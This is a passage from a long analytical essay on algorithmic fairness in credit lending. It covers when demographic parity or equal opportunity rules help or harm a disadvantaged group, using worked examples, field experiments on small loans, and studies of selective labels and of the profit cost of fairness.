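With this information, equalizing approval rates lowers accuracy by at least 3 points, however many models the lender trains. Better information about who would repay would not prevent a drop in accuracy, since equal approval rates would lower even a perfect model's accuracy from 100% to 91%. The drop would disappear only if the two groups had equal shares of people above the threshold.

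Many lenders probably have not reached the frontier. On the Adult data, Wilms and Heitz's thresholds were more accurate than a published algorithm at the same gap in approval rates. The algorithm had no access to group membership, but it still learned something close to a separate threshold for each group, presumably because other facts about a person indicated their group. To measure its distance from the frontier, a lender needs good estimates of the chances of repayment in each group, which selective labels make hard to get.

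A conflict therefore remains when the label is sound, the lender has already made the cheap improvements, and its best thresholds still leave the groups unequal on the chosen measure. Better data can remove the conflict for equal opportunity and predictive equality, because a perfect model satisfies both, but not for demographic parity unless the groups repay at the same rate.

### Choosing among the remaining models

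These results shorten the list of models a lender needs to compare. If one model is better for both the lender and the disadvantaged group, there is no reason to keep the other. But a search based on accuracy and approval gaps can discard the wrong models. In the example, such a search would keep the rule that denies 30 more people in group A, which does nothing for group B, and discard the rule that approves 30 more people in group B. Those 30 loans would produce 9 repayments and 21 defaults, so they would help group B on balance if the harm from a default were less than 3/7 of the benefit from a repaid loan.

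Measuring the gap between groups by welfare instead of approvals doesn't solve the problem. In one of Wilms and Heitz's examples, a default harms a person as much as a repaid loan helps. The cheapest way for the lender to equalize the groups' average welfare is then to approve people in the better-off group who are unlikely to repay and reject those who are most likely to. This achieves equality largely by making the better-off group worse off.

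Their framework also allows the lender to maximise the welfare of the worst-off group, which is closer to what Buijsman wants. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that this group breaks even at a 67% chance of repayment and the lender at 82%. A threshold above 82% or below 67% would be worse for both sides. Between the two, lowering the threshold helps the group but costs the lender money, and the frontier does not determine how much the lender should give up.

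## When a fairness rule leaves the protected group worse off

Lowering the approval threshold for a disadvantaged group helps the group only down to the chance of repayment at which a loan's expected benefit to the borrower equals its expected harm. If the lender has to equalise approval rates, it may need to go below that point, where the extra loans do borrowers more harm than good on average.

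In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) worked out when fairness rules harm the protected group by increasing its approvals. Other researchers have since found that a rule can also harm the group by reducing its approvals.

### How lending changes a group's credit scores

Liu and colleagues used credit scores as their measure of welfare. In their model, a borrower's score rises after repaying a loan and falls after defaulting, while people who get no loan keep the same score. Their simulation used a gain of 75 points and a loss of 150, so the average change in a group's scores is

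(75 × correct approvals − 150 × mistaken approvals) / number of people in the group.

This is the net effect per person, with a harm ratio of 2 and a break-even chance of 67%.

The lender approves the people with the highest scores first, so each additional loan goes to someone less likely to repay. Suppose group B, the disadvantaged group, consists of five equal bands of applicants:

| Approval rate in group B | Chance of repaying in the last band approved | Average score change across group B |
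|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 |
| 40% | 80% | +16.5 |
| 60% | 50% | +9 |
| 80% | 30% | −7.5 |
| 100% | 10% | −33 |

Liu and colleagues call the graph of this average against the approval rate the outcome curve. It rises as long as new borrowers have more than a 67% chance of repaying, and then it falls. Here it peaks at an approval rate of 40% and drops to zero at about 71%. Above that rate, the group's average score is lower than if nobody had received a loan, which they call active harm.

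They also compare each rule with what a profit-maximising lender would do. If that lender approves 20% of group B, the average score rises by 10.5 points. Any approval rate between 20% and 56% raises it by more. Rates above 56% do worse than the profit-maximising rate, which they call relative harm, although the loans still raise the average score at rates up to 71%.

A denial does not lower the applicant's credit score in this model. In reality it can lower the score slightly, but Liu and colleagues note that the effect is small compared with that of a default. If a lender wrongly rejects many people in one group, the model represents the harm as a growing gap between the groups' scores.

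### Where each rule falls on the curve

Liu and colleagues assume that any loan profitable on average also raises the borrower's expected score. This is true when the lender's ratio of loss to gain is higher than the borrower's, which they find plausible because a bank can lose the whole loan but earns only the interest. Under this assumption, a profit-maximising lender never lends past the peak of the curve, so it never causes active harm. If the borrower's ratio were higher, the lender could lend past the peak even without a fairness rule.

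The effect of demographic parity depends on the size of the disadvantaged group. Suppose the lender loses five times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it approves only applicants with at least an 83% chance of repaying. Without a fairness rule, it approves 20% of group B. In group A, 80% of applicants have a 95% chance of repaying and the rest have a 50% chance, so it approves 80% of the group.

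Under demographic parity, the lender has to choose one approval rate for both groups. If it earns 1 on a repaid loan, it earns 0.7 on average from each good applicant in group A. To keep all of those loans, it has to approve 80% of group B as well, and the last band has only a 30% chance of repaying. Each loan to that band loses 3.2 on average. The lender will accept this if group B is small enough:

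| Group B's share of all applicants | Approval rate the lender chooses for both groups | Average score change in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 18% | 80% | −7.5 |
| 18% to 26% | 60% | +9 |
| 26% to 78% | 40% | +16.5 |

The same rule therefore causes active harm to a small group and relative harm to a somewhat larger one, but produces the best possible result for a medium-sized one. Liu and colleagues proved in general that demographic parity causes active harm to a disadvantaged group that is a small enough share of applicants, if lending to that group at the majority's approval rate would lower its average score.

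*Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020) offers another explanation. Maximising profit under a parity rule is equivalent to maximising a mixture of profit and an implied measure of welfare, which gives positive weight to the disadvantaged group and negative weight to the advantaged one. Under demographic parity, the implied benefit of an approval is the same whether the person has a 90% or a 30% chance of repaying. The lender in the example behaves as if someone were paying it at least 3.2 for every additional approval in group B.

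Approving people who would default doesn't help a lender satisfy equal opportunity, so this rule tends to lead to more cautious lending than demographic parity. If group B makes up 15% of applicants, the lender would satisfy equal opportunity by approving 60% of group B and about 77% of group A. Group B's average score would rise by 9 points, slightly less than with no rule, whereas under demographic parity it would fall by 7.5 points.

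Liu and colleagues found a class of cases like this. Two groups have score distributions of the same shape, but one is shifted lower, and the chance of repayment rises linearly with the score. If lending to everyone in the disadvantaged group who scores above its average would raise the group's scores, then for some group sizes demographic parity causes active harm and equal opportunity does not. With other distributions, demographic parity can be the safer rule.

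### The simulation with real credit scores

Liu and colleagues tested the model on the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used, keeping only Black and white people and setting their shares at 18% and 82%. They estimated each group's chance of repaying at each score from the data, then compared two lenders:

| Lender's loss from a default, relative to its gain from a repaid loan | Lender's break-even chance | Effect of demographic parity on Black people's average score |
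|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | Falls (active harm) |
| 10 | 91% | No active harm |

Neither profit maximisation nor equal opportunity caused active harm with either lender. With the first lender, they had similar effects on Black people's scores.

Demographic parity does less damage with the second lender because that lender is more cautious with everyone. It approves a smaller share of white applicants, so the approval rate it must match for the minority group is lower. Liu and colleagues add that fairness rules may help the minority group more with such a lender, since it would otherwise turn away many people who would gain from a loan.

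The score data are real, but the researchers chose the gain of 75 points and the loss of 150. If the loss were smaller relative to the gain, lenders could approve more of the group before its average score fell. The simulation shows that demographic parity could cause active harm under plausible conditions, but not that it has done so in an actual market. Changes in credit scores also capture only part of a loan's effect on a borrower's life.

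Liu and colleagues suggest that, instead of following the parity rule, the lender set a limit on how much profit it is willing to give up, then choose the approval rate that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most within that limit. This is very close to what Buijsman recommends, and it requires no comparison with the other group. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the result is only as reliable as the estimate of how loans affect borrowers.

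### Harm without any delay

In the cases so far, the group suffers because people default later. Equal opportunity can also hurt a group immediately if it leads lenders to refuse loans to people who would have repaid them. *Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2019) gives an example, which works out as follows with 63 people in each group.

In group B, 21 people are certain to repay and 42 are certain to default. In group A, 42 people have a 75% chance of repaying and 21 have a 25% chance. The lender loses twice as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it approves everyone with more than a 67% chance of repaying. It approves 21 people in group B and 42 in group A, so group B gets half as many loans.

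Equal opportunity, however, treats group B as the favoured one, because the lender approves all the repayers in group B but only six sevenths of those in group A. The lender could equalise these rates by lending to riskier people in group A, but denying 3 of the 21 reliable applicants in group B costs less. Group B, the disadvantaged group, then receives 18 loans instead of 21, and it is worse off at any harm ratio because all three people denied would have repaid.

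Liu and colleagues had already described how equal opportunity can reduce a group's approvals. This happens when a profit-maximising lender would approve a smaller share of that group than of the other group, but a larger share of its repayers. They attribute this to high inequality within the group, such as group B's split between people certain to repay and people certain to default.

Ben-Porat and colleagues attribute the harm to a mismatch between the rule and what people value. In their example everyone benefits equally from a loan, but equal opportunity compares only the share of repayers in each group who get loans. They propose a more general rule, in which a regulator specifies how much each kind of loan is worth to each kind of borrower. The lender then maximises profit while keeping the average benefit equal across the two groups.

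Demographic parity is the version of this rule that counts every loan equally. In the example, the lender would still make 21 loans to group B but would cut group A's from 42 to 21. Equal opportunity counts only repaid loans and adjusts for the number of repayers in each group. A regulator could also give larger loans more weight or account for differences in interest rates.

If the regulator's values are right, equalising welfare never makes the disadvantaged group worse off. The lender's profit from each group is highest at the welfare level the lender would choose freely, and falls steadily on either side. The most profitable common level must therefore lie between the two groups' original levels, so moving to it cannot lower the disadvantaged group's welfare or raise the other group's.

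The regulator does not need to get the values exactly right. Ben-Porat and colleagues proved that the rule still helps the disadvantaged group, or at least does not harm it, if the same group is disadvantaged under both the regulator's values and people's true values. If the regulator estimates the value of every loan to within a factor of 1.5, the rule will not harm that group when one group's estimated welfare is more than 2.25 times the other's.

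This guarantee assumes that a loan benefits every type of applicant on average, on the grounds that nobody would apply for a loan they expected to harm them. Ben-Porat and colleagues write that allowing for harmful loans would not change their results, but this guarantee can then fail. In the earlier example with five bands, group B is the disadvantaged one whether welfare is measured by approvals or credit scores. Demographic parity still lowers its average score by 7.5 points if the group makes up less than 18% of applicants. This happens because the group receives loans that are bad for it, and the theorem only rules out harm from losing beneficial loans.

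### When both groups lose approvals

A stricter fairness rule can also lower both groups' approval rates. Hu and Chen (2020) studied this in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* using a support vector machine. They limited how closely group membership could be associated with a person's position relative to the model's boundary, then gradually tightened the limit and tracked each person's result.

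Tightening the limit made the model fit its training data less well, but often changed nobody's result. At certain points, it flipped one person's result. Sometimes that person lost an approval, so the tighter limit reduced the model's accuracy and hurt one person without helping anyone.

Hu and Chen conclude that someone who always prefers the "fairer" model violates the Pareto principle. Under this principle, a planner should not prefer one option to another if it makes no one better off. A person who looks only at the fairness measure will sometimes choose a model that leaves at least one group worse off and none better off.

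They also ran the test on the Adult dataset, treating a prediction that someone earned more than $50,000 as a credit approval. Tightening the limit generally helped women and hurt men, as intended, but there were exceptions. For example, tightening it from about 0.045 to about 0.015 reduced approvals for both women and men.

Hu and Chen measure welfare by the share of people approved, so they do not count the harm from defaults. If the people who lost approvals would have defaulted, a group could be better off with fewer loans. Hu and Chen acknowledge this and note that someone could define welfare differently. They also accept that a large gap between groups might be objectionable in itself, which is a moral question outside their mathematics.

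Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, found that a fairness rule can reduce approvals in both groups even with the best possible model and unlimited data, so the result is not specific to one algorithm. The outcome depends on whether the lender may use group membership in its decisions.

If a lender may use group membership in its decisions, it can raise the threshold for one group and lower it for the other. Yang and colleagues proved that under demographic parity, equal opportunity or predictive equality, the rate being equalized then never falls for the disadvantaged group and never rises for the advantaged group. The disadvantaged group is the one with the lower rate on the chosen measure, so this guarantee would not have protected group B in Ben-Porat and colleagues' example, where group A was the disadvantaged one under equal opportunity.

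American lenders generally may not use race or sex in this way, so they have to change how they treat applicants with certain characteristics, whichever group those applicants belong to. Suppose there are 100 people in each group and the lender can tell only which of three types they are:

| Type of applicant | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Very profitable | 20 | 20 |
| Just profitable | 40 | 10 |
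| Very unprofitable | 40 | 70 |

The lender originally approves the first two types, which make up 60% of group A and 30% of group B. The cheapest way to equalise the approval rates is to turn down everyone in the middle row. The lender then approves 20% of each group, and 10 people in group B lose their loans because they resemble people in group A. Yang and colleagues call such people masked candidates.

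The opposite can also happen. If the people in the bottom row were only slightly unprofitable and those in the middle row very profitable, the lender would do better to approve everyone, and both groups would get more loans. Whether that helped them would depend on how many people repaid.

Yang and colleagues also found that when the lender can use group membership, a fairness rule never raises the share of approved applicants in the disadvantaged group who repay, and usually lowers it. They warn that the additional defaults could hurt the borrowers and make the whole group look riskier. But a lower repayment rate does not by itself mean the group is worse off. In the example with five bands, raising group B's approval rate from 20% to 40% lowers the repayment rate from 90% to 85% but raises the average score change from 10.5 to 16.5 points.

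A lender can avoid hurting both groups by considering welfare before fairness. *Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) proposes finding all the policies under which neither group could be made better off without making the other worse off, and then choosing the fairest of them. The lender would then never choose a policy that was worse for both groups than another available policy.

### When lending more also pays the lender

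Loans can improve borrowers' prospects as well as damage them, and a lender may later benefit from the improvement. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) adapts Liu and colleagues' model to examine whether a policy that looks worse for the lender could be better for it once applicants return for another loan.

A first loan to an applicant exactly at the lender's break-even chance of repayment makes no profit or loss on average. If the applicant repays, their score goes up and the next loan will probably be profitable. If they default, the lender can turn them down next time and lose nothing more. The lender is better off approving this applicant than denying them, provided that repaying one loan makes someone more likely to repay the next. The same is true of applicants slightly below the break-even chance.

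Valdrighi and colleagues simulated this with 500,000 applicants, 12% of them Black, drawn from the 2003 credit score data. The lender lost five times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan. They compared two kinds of fairness, one that lowers the rejection rate of the group rejected more often and one that narrows the gap between the two groups' rejection rates.

With the first kind, the lender did best in the second round after lowering its threshold for Black applicants from a score of about 655 to about 580. The threshold for white applicants stayed at around 600. The best threshold for Black applicants was about 620 if repaying a loan raised a score by 37.5 points instead of 75, and about 550 if it raised a score by 150 points. A lender that gave no weight to fairness did worse by both measures in all three cases.

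The second kind of fairness corresponds to demographic parity, and the lender did best by ignoring it. When it closed the gap in approval rates, it also raised the threshold for white applicants, to about 700 at some settings. White applicants were the large majority, so losing good customers among them outweighed the gain from new Black customers. The study is evidence for lending more to a disadvantaged group, but not for equalising approval rates by cutting loans to everyone else.

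The comparison includes only the second round of loans. In the first round, the lender loses almost nothing on applicants just below its break-even chance of repayment, but its losses grow as it lowers the threshold further. A lender would have to weigh those losses against its later gains before dropping its threshold by 75 points.

Valdrighi and colleagues also measured fairness by rejections, so a fairer policy in their simulation is not necessarily better for borrowers. Repaying a loan raised a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowered it by 150, so a loan raised the expected score only for borrowers with more than a 67% chance of repaying. In most of their simulations, a denial lowered the applicant's score by 50 points, so a loan was better than a denial for anyone with more than a 44% chance of repaying. That assumption makes lending look considerably better than in Liu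 and colleagues' model, where a denial had no effect.

In another test, repaying a loan was assumed to have no effect on a borrower's score, while defaulting lowered it by 150 points. Lending to more Black applicants then left them less likely to repay in future. A lender that measured its success by profit did worse as a result, but one that measured it by accuracy appeared to improve, because applicants who had already defaulted were easier to reject correctly. Rising accuracy after a policy change can therefore be a sign that the policy has harmed people.

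Both models follow borrowers through only one round of changes. Valdrighi and colleagues, summarising the research on repeated decisions, write that imposing a fairness rule in every round may not produce fairness over the whole period and may even harm the disadvantaged group. Liu and colleagues doubt that such models can predict very far ahead, because changes in the wider economy may eventually matter more than the lender's policy.

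### When a parity rule helps

A parity rule is most likely to help when the lender has been rejecting people who would benefit from a loan, and can match the other group's approval rate without approving many people who would not benefit. Both conditions hold in the five-band example if group B makes up 26% to 78% of applicants. Demographic parity then raises group B's approval rate from 20% to 40%, and the average score rises by 16.5 points instead of 10.5.

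For a smaller group, a looser rule may work better than a strict one. If group B makes up 15% of applicants, strict demographic parity raises its approval rate to 80% and does active harm. If a regulator allowed approval rates to differ by up to 40 percentage points, the lender would approve 40% of group B and 80% of group A, and group B would again gain 16.5 points. Liu and colleagues showed that penalising the gap, instead of forbidding it, also produces policies between profit maximisation and strict parity.

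It also helps if the lender can set a separate threshold for each group and the fairness measure correctly identifies which group is worse off. Under those conditions, the disadvantaged group does not lose approvals, so the only remaining danger is too many bad loans. Where the law forbids separate thresholds, a lender can check before adopting a rule whether the cheapest way to comply would be to deny loans to people in both groups.

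A temporary rule can have lasting benefits if it gives people a chance to build skills or a track record. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier labour market model by Hu and Chen in which requiring demographic parity for temporary jobs eventually leads to equal outcomes in permanent ones. A first loan might similarly help someone with no credit history establish a good record, though a default would damage it.

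The case for a parity rule is also stronger when the lender's data underestimate the disadvantaged group's scores. Liu and colleagues proved that such a lender approves too few people in the group, both with and without demographic parity. The same is true under equal opportunity if the errors meet a further condition. A profit-maximising lender then starts further below the best approval rate, so a fairness rule can raise approvals further before it does harm.

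Suppose group B makes up 25% of applicants and the lender underestimates each group B applicant's chance of repaying by 10 percentage points. Without a fairness rule, it approves nobody in group B, because even the best applicants appear to have only an 80% chance of repaying. Under demographic parity it approves 40%, which is the best rate for the group. With accurate information, it would approve 60% under the same rule, leaving the group slightly worse off than with no rule. But if group B made up only 15% of applicants, the lender would approve 80% of them under demographic parity despite its error, and their average score would still fall by 7.5 points.

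## How much repaid loans help and defaults hurt

Most fairness papers assume how much a repaid loan helps a borrower and how much a default hurts. Economists have measured the two effects together for small consumer loans by having lenders approve some rejected applicants at random. In the two main experiments, the extra loans left borrowers better off on average, although roughly a quarter defaulted. This suggests that a default on a small loan does at most two or three times as much harm as a repaid loan does good. The ratio is probably higher for mortgages, because a family that defaults can lose its home.

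### A second look at rejected applicants

For *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2008) worked with a South African company that made small loans to working people at an annual rate of 200%. A new customer who borrowed 1,000 rand usually owed 367.50 rand a month for four months, or 1,470 rand in all. The median loan in the experiment was $127, about 40% of the borrower's monthly income.

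About 3,000 new customers applied at eight branches over two months in 2004. Loan officers approved 1,405 of them as usual and firmly rejected 705, for reasons such as suspected fraud or a very poor credit history. The other 787 were borderline cases whom the company would normally have turned down. A computer picked 325 of these at random for the officers to approve. The officers had a financial incentive to be cautious, and they lent to only 53% of the applicants the computer picked. They also lent to 2% of the other 462.

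A survey firm that knew nothing about the experiment interviewed 626 of the 787 households six to twelve months later, after the loans had come due.

| Outcome | Applicants picked for approval, compared with the rest |
|---|---|
| Has a job | 11 points more likely |
| Someone in the household went hungry in the past month | 5.8 points less likely |
| Household income is above the poverty line | 7.4 points more likely |
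| Mental health | 0.15 standard deviations worse |
| Average of all outcomes | 0.07 standard deviations better |

An improvement of 0.07 standard deviations is roughly a move from the 50th to the 53rd percentile. These figures compare everyone the computer picked with everyone it did not, and only about half of those it picked got a loan. The effects on the people who borrowed should therefore be about twice as large.

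All the applicants had jobs when they applied, so the loans seem to have helped people keep their jobs. Karlan and Zinman suggest that some borrowers used the money to deal with problems that would have kept them from getting to work. The findings on poverty and mental health are less certain than those on hunger and jobs. The decline in mental health was statistically clear only among women.

Karlan and Zinman also checked credit records up to 27 months after the applications. The applicants picked for approval were about 7 percentage points more likely to have a credit score, and among people with scores, theirs were no lower. If the loans had pulled many people into a debt spiral, their scores should have fallen by then.

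Borrowers repaid 71.5% of the 172 extra loans in full, compared with 76.4% of the company's ordinary loans to new customers. The company had therefore been rejecting some people who were almost as reliable as those it accepted. But the officers chose which borderline applicants to approve, and they probably chose the safer ones. The experiment also did not include the 705 people they had firmly rejected.

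### Digital loans in Nigeria, Kenya and Malawi

*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar trial with a Nigerian company that lends through a smartphone app. The first loan averaged about $15 and was due after 28 days, with interest of 15% to 22% a month. The company approved half of the 46,937 new applicants in the trial regardless of their credit score, and the other half only if they scored above its usual cutoff.

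The researchers surveyed 1,618 of these people about three months later. Among those below the cutoff, automatic approval raised well-being by 0.28 standard deviations, roughly a move from the 50th to the 61st percentile. Most of the improvement came from fewer symptoms of depression. Approval had no clear effect on income, spending or the ability to cope with an emergency, and the researchers could rule out large effects in either direction.

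The company also randomly varied the size of the first loan, from about $3 to $36. Larger offers had no measurable effect on well-being. This is a problem for measures based on the total value of loans, such as Lee and Floridi's, because a lender could raise its total by making bigger loans without leaving borrowers noticeably better off.

The Nigerian results have two weaknesses. Borrowers had not yet repaid 46% of the credit at the time of the survey, so some of the harm from defaults may have come later. The survey also covered only about 3% of the people in the trial, because participants had to reply to a text message. People struggling with debt may have been less willing to reply.

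Studies in Kenya and Malawi compared people just above a lender's cutoff with people just below it. In Kenya, households just above the cutoff were about 6 percentage points less likely to go without something after a financial shock (Bharadwaj, Jack and Suri, as reported by Björkegren and colleagues). *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?* (Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson, 2024) found no evidence that small digital loans in Malawi lowered people's sense of well-being. This is surprising because most borrowers did not know the terms of their loans, repaid late and paid substantial late fees.

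Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit*, a review of this research, concludes that the average borrower gained slightly in well-being but not economically. Studies that could separate cause from correlation found no harm, but surveys and other descriptive evidence showed growing problems with debt stress, overcharging and abusive debt collection. Both can be true if most borrowers gain a little and some lose a lot. Payday loans in rich countries are also small and expensive, and research on them has found both good and bad effects on borrowers.

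### From an average effect to a harm ratio

These experiments put an upper limit on the harm ratio. If a share p of the extra borrowers repay, rearranging the break-even formula shows that the loans help on average only if

c/b < p / (1 − p).

In South Africa, 71.5% of the extra loans were repaid in full and the average effect was positive, so the harm ratio must have been below 71.5/28.5, or about 2.5. In Nigeria, 23% of borrowers defaulted at least once, which gives a limit of about 3.3. The true limit there is probably lower, because the 23% covers all borrowers and the people below the cutoff were presumably riskier. If 40% of them defaulted, the limit would be 1.5.

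The experiments don't set a lower limit on the harm from a default. Someone who defaults on a small unsecured loan keeps whatever they bought with it. The Nigerian company charged no late fees and just refused to lend to defaulters again, so a default may have harmed some borrowers very little. The South African company used collection agents, court summonses and deductions from wages, which probably did more harm.

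For small loans like these, any ratio from nearly 0 to about 2.5 is plausible. That range includes the ratio of 2 that Liu and colleagues assume, but not the ratio of 5 in the German credit data. If the ratio had been 5 in South Africa, the extra loans would have left borrowers worse off on average.

The limit also depends on which outcomes count. The South African loans worsened mental health on average, so if only mental health counts, either the harm ratio was above 2.5 or even repaid loans were harmful.

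In principle, a lender could estimate b and c separately by approving applicants at random in two groups with different repayment rates. Suppose 90% repay in one group and the loans raise its welfare by an average of 7 points, while 60% repay in the other and its welfare falls by 2 points. Then

0.9b − 0.1c = 7 and 0.6b − 0.4c = −2,

so b is 10, c is 20 and the harm ratio is 2.

This works only if borrowers in both groups gain and lose the same amounts, and the Nigerian trial gives some reason to doubt that. Björkegren and colleagues found signs that approval helped people with low credit scores more than people with high ones. If b and c were the same for everyone, riskier borrowers should have gained less. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the estimates are imprecise. Still, people who find it hard to borrow may gain more from a loan.

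### Losing a home

Mortgages are much larger than these loans, and a lender can take the home of a borrower who defaults. Some of the best evidence on how foreclosure affects people comes from courts that assign cases to judges at random. Diamond, Guren and Tan (2020) compared Chicago-area homeowners whose foreclosure cases went to stricter judges with those whose cases went to more lenient ones. They found that foreclosure led to unstable housing, lower home ownership and financial distress.

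Dobbie and Song (2015) used the same approach to study Chapter 13 bankruptcy, which protects Americans from their creditors while they repay part of what they owe. Protection raised annual earnings by more than $5,000 and lowered the chance of foreclosure within five years by 19 percentage points, mainly because people whose cases were dismissed went on to do worse.

A damaged credit record may do less harm than the debt itself. Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2020) found that when an old bankruptcy disappeared from people's credit reports, their credit scores and borrowing rose, but their employment and earnings did not change.

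These studies measure the harm of losing a home or staying in debt but not the benefit of a repaid mortgage, so they do not give a harm ratio for mortgages. Many defaults also never lead to foreclosure, and some borrowers catch up on their payments.

The average harm of a mortgage default depends heavily on how many defaults end in foreclosure. Suppose a foreclosure does ten times as much harm as a repaid mortgage does good, and a default that the borrower later makes up does half as much harm as a repaid mortgage does good. If a fifth of defaults end in foreclosure, the average harm ratio is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 2.4. If half do, it is 5.25. The same lending policy could therefore help borrowers when house prices are rising and harm them in a slump, when owners cannot sell for enough to clear their debts. A mortgage lender should compare its models over a wider range of harm ratios than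 a lender making small loans, perhaps up to 10.

### Why lenders cannot see whom they wrongly reject

A lender also needs to know what share of rejected applicants would have repaid. Its own records cannot provide this because they show repayment only for people who got loans, a problem known as selective labels.

The assumption that rejected applicants would have behaved like similar applicants who got loans can be badly wrong. Suppose 100 people have the same credit score, and a loan officer rejects 40 of them because they gave evasive answers. Of the 60 approved, 54 repay, but only 24 of the 40 rejected would have repaid. A model trained on the lender's records would predict a 90% chance of repayment for anyone with that score, but the true figure for all 100 people is 78%.

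Researchers have several ways round the problem:

| Method | Whose repayment it reveals | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Approve at random | Rejected applicants whom the lender picks by chance | The lender really does lend to those it picks |
| Compare people at a cutoff | Applicants close to the cutoff | People just above and just below it are otherwise alike |
| Compare strict and lenient loan officers | Applicants on whom the officers disagree | Applicants reach officers at random |
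| Look at loans from other lenders | Applicants whom one lender rejected and another approved | They would have repaid the first lender equally well |
| Look at other debts | Rejected applicants who have credit elsewhere | They would have treated the new loan like their existing debts |

Random approval needs the weakest assumptions, but the lender must be willing to make some loans it expects to lose money on. Comparing loan officers avoids this requirement. Suppose a bank divides 200 applicants at random between a strict officer and a lenient one. The strict officer approves 50, of whom 45 repay, and the lenient one approves 70, of whom 59 repay. If the lenient officer would also have approved everyone the strict one did, borrowers repay 14 of the 20 extra loans, or 70%. The calculation fails if the officers prefer different kinds of applicant.

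The first three methods can also show how loans affect people's lives. The last two show only whether people repay.

Elzayn and colleagues relied on loans from other lenders, but their mortgage data did not identify applicants, so they had to match applications that appeared to come from the same person. Nobody can take out two first mortgages on the same property, so if two matched applications had both led to loans, they must have come from different people. Using this check, they estimated that more than 92% of their matches were correct.

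They then looked at applicants whom one lender had approved and another had rejected. Among these borderline applicants, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers. This may be because lenders were trying to approve more Black applicants, or because their models underestimated the risk. Elzayn and colleagues found that Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers with the same credit score, and that more sophisticated models trained without race had a similar bias.

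If this pattern holds, lowering the threshold for Black mortgage applicants would bring in borrowers who are riskier than the white applicants who now barely qualify. That would matter to a lender, but the borrowers could still gain if enough of them repaid. The method also provides no evidence about people whom every lender rejected.

### Lower thresholds in poorer neighbourhoods

Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022), in *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, used repayment data to estimate the effects of a fairer threshold. They trained models on a sample of American credit records from 2000 to 2021 to predict whether someone would fall at least 90 days behind on any debt within two years. They dealt with selective labels by assuming that people would treat a new loan like their existing debts. This approach leaves out people with no credit record and ignores the possibility that the new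 loan itself could push someone into default.

The disadvantaged group was people living in low- and moderate-income areas, where the median income is below 80% of the wider metropolitan area's median. With a single threshold in the latest training data, the lender approved 85% of the people in these areas who would not default, compared with 91% elsewhere. The researchers then lowered the threshold in the poorer areas until the two rates were equal and left it unchanged everywhere else.

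They reported these results for the poorer areas, using their better model on data from 2004 to 2019:

| Per 1,000 people in poorer areas | One threshold | Lower threshold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approvals | 586 | 682 | +96 |
| Mistaken approvals | 23 | 41 | +18 |

On these figures, about 84% of the extra borrowers repay, and the group gains as long as a default hurts less than 5.3 times (96/18) as much as a repaid loan helps.

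However, these figures do not fit well with the rest of the study. The researchers assumed that a lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. The table's 96 extra repaid loans and 18 extra defaults would then increase profit, since 96 − 4 × 18 = 24, but the researchers report that profit falls by about 0.6%. They also report an original gap of 6 to 7 percentage points between the areas. About 860 of every 1,000 people in the poorer areas would not default, so closing that gap should add only 52 to 60 correct approvals, not 96.

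With 52 to 60 extra correct approvals and 18 mistaken ones, the lender would lose money, as reported, and the group would gain only if the harm ratio were below about 3. That cutoff is still above the limit of 2.5 from South Africa, so the lower threshold would probably help if the loans were small and unsecured. The result is less clear for mortgages. A lender could also lower the threshold only part of the way, to exclude the riskiest of the extra borrowers.

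Meursault and colleagues also compared a traditional statistical model with a more advanced machine-learning one. On a scale where the highest profit is 1,000, the traditional model with one threshold scored just under 990, and the machine-learning model with the lower threshold for poorer areas scored just under 995. A lender that changed both its model and its thresholds would therefore earn slightly more and also close the gap.

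The lower threshold still costs the lender money, because the lender could have earned 1,000 by adopting the better model and keeping one threshold. The better model makes fairness easier to afford, but only for lenders that have not already upgraded. It is unclear whether American law allows separate thresholds by neighbourhood, since neighbourhood income is correlated with race.

### How much profit fairness costs

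In *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi and colleagues (2022) measured the cost to lenders of making models fairer, using seven credit datasets with between 1,000 and 307,511 people in each. The protected group was applicants under 25, so the results may not carry over to race. The researchers compared eight methods of making a model fairer with an ordinary model. They measured fairness mainly by how far error rates differed between the two age groups, a measure that combines equal opportunity and predictive equality.

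Four of the methods show how much the results varied:

| Method | Change in profit | Improvement in fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise the model in training if its predictions depend on age group | −4% | 9% |
| Resample past loans to balance the groups | −23% | 61% |
| Approve younger applicants and reject older ones in close cases | −31% | 75% |
| Choose cutoffs meant to equalise error rates | −60% | −11% |

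The last method cost the most and left error rates further apart, even though it was meant to equalize them. A lender that tried only this method might wrongly conclude that it could not afford to be fair.

The best models did much better than the average method. On a scale where 0 means equal error rates, lenders could bring the gap below 0.2 by giving up an average of 4.9% of their profit. Closing it completely cost more than 35%. The researchers picked these models by their results on the test data, so a lender choosing in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

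The profit figures also depend on generous assumptions about defaults. A repaid loan earns the lender 26.6% of its value, while a default costs it only 27.5% on average, because many defaulters eventually repay some or all of the money. A default therefore costs the lender about as much as a repaid loan earns, whereas in the other studies it costs about four times as much.

The published formula also double-counts the missed profit from rejected applicants who would have repaid, the kind of mistake Elkan warned about. The double-counting lowers the break-even chance of repayment from 51% to 34%, which makes lending to risky applicants look cheaper than it is. Lenders with thinner margins could face higher costs.

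Lenders see repayment outcomes only for the loans they made, a problem called selective labels. Their data can therefore show what would happen if a lender rejected some of its past customers, but not if it accepted people it used to turn away.

### Could a fair model ruin the lender?

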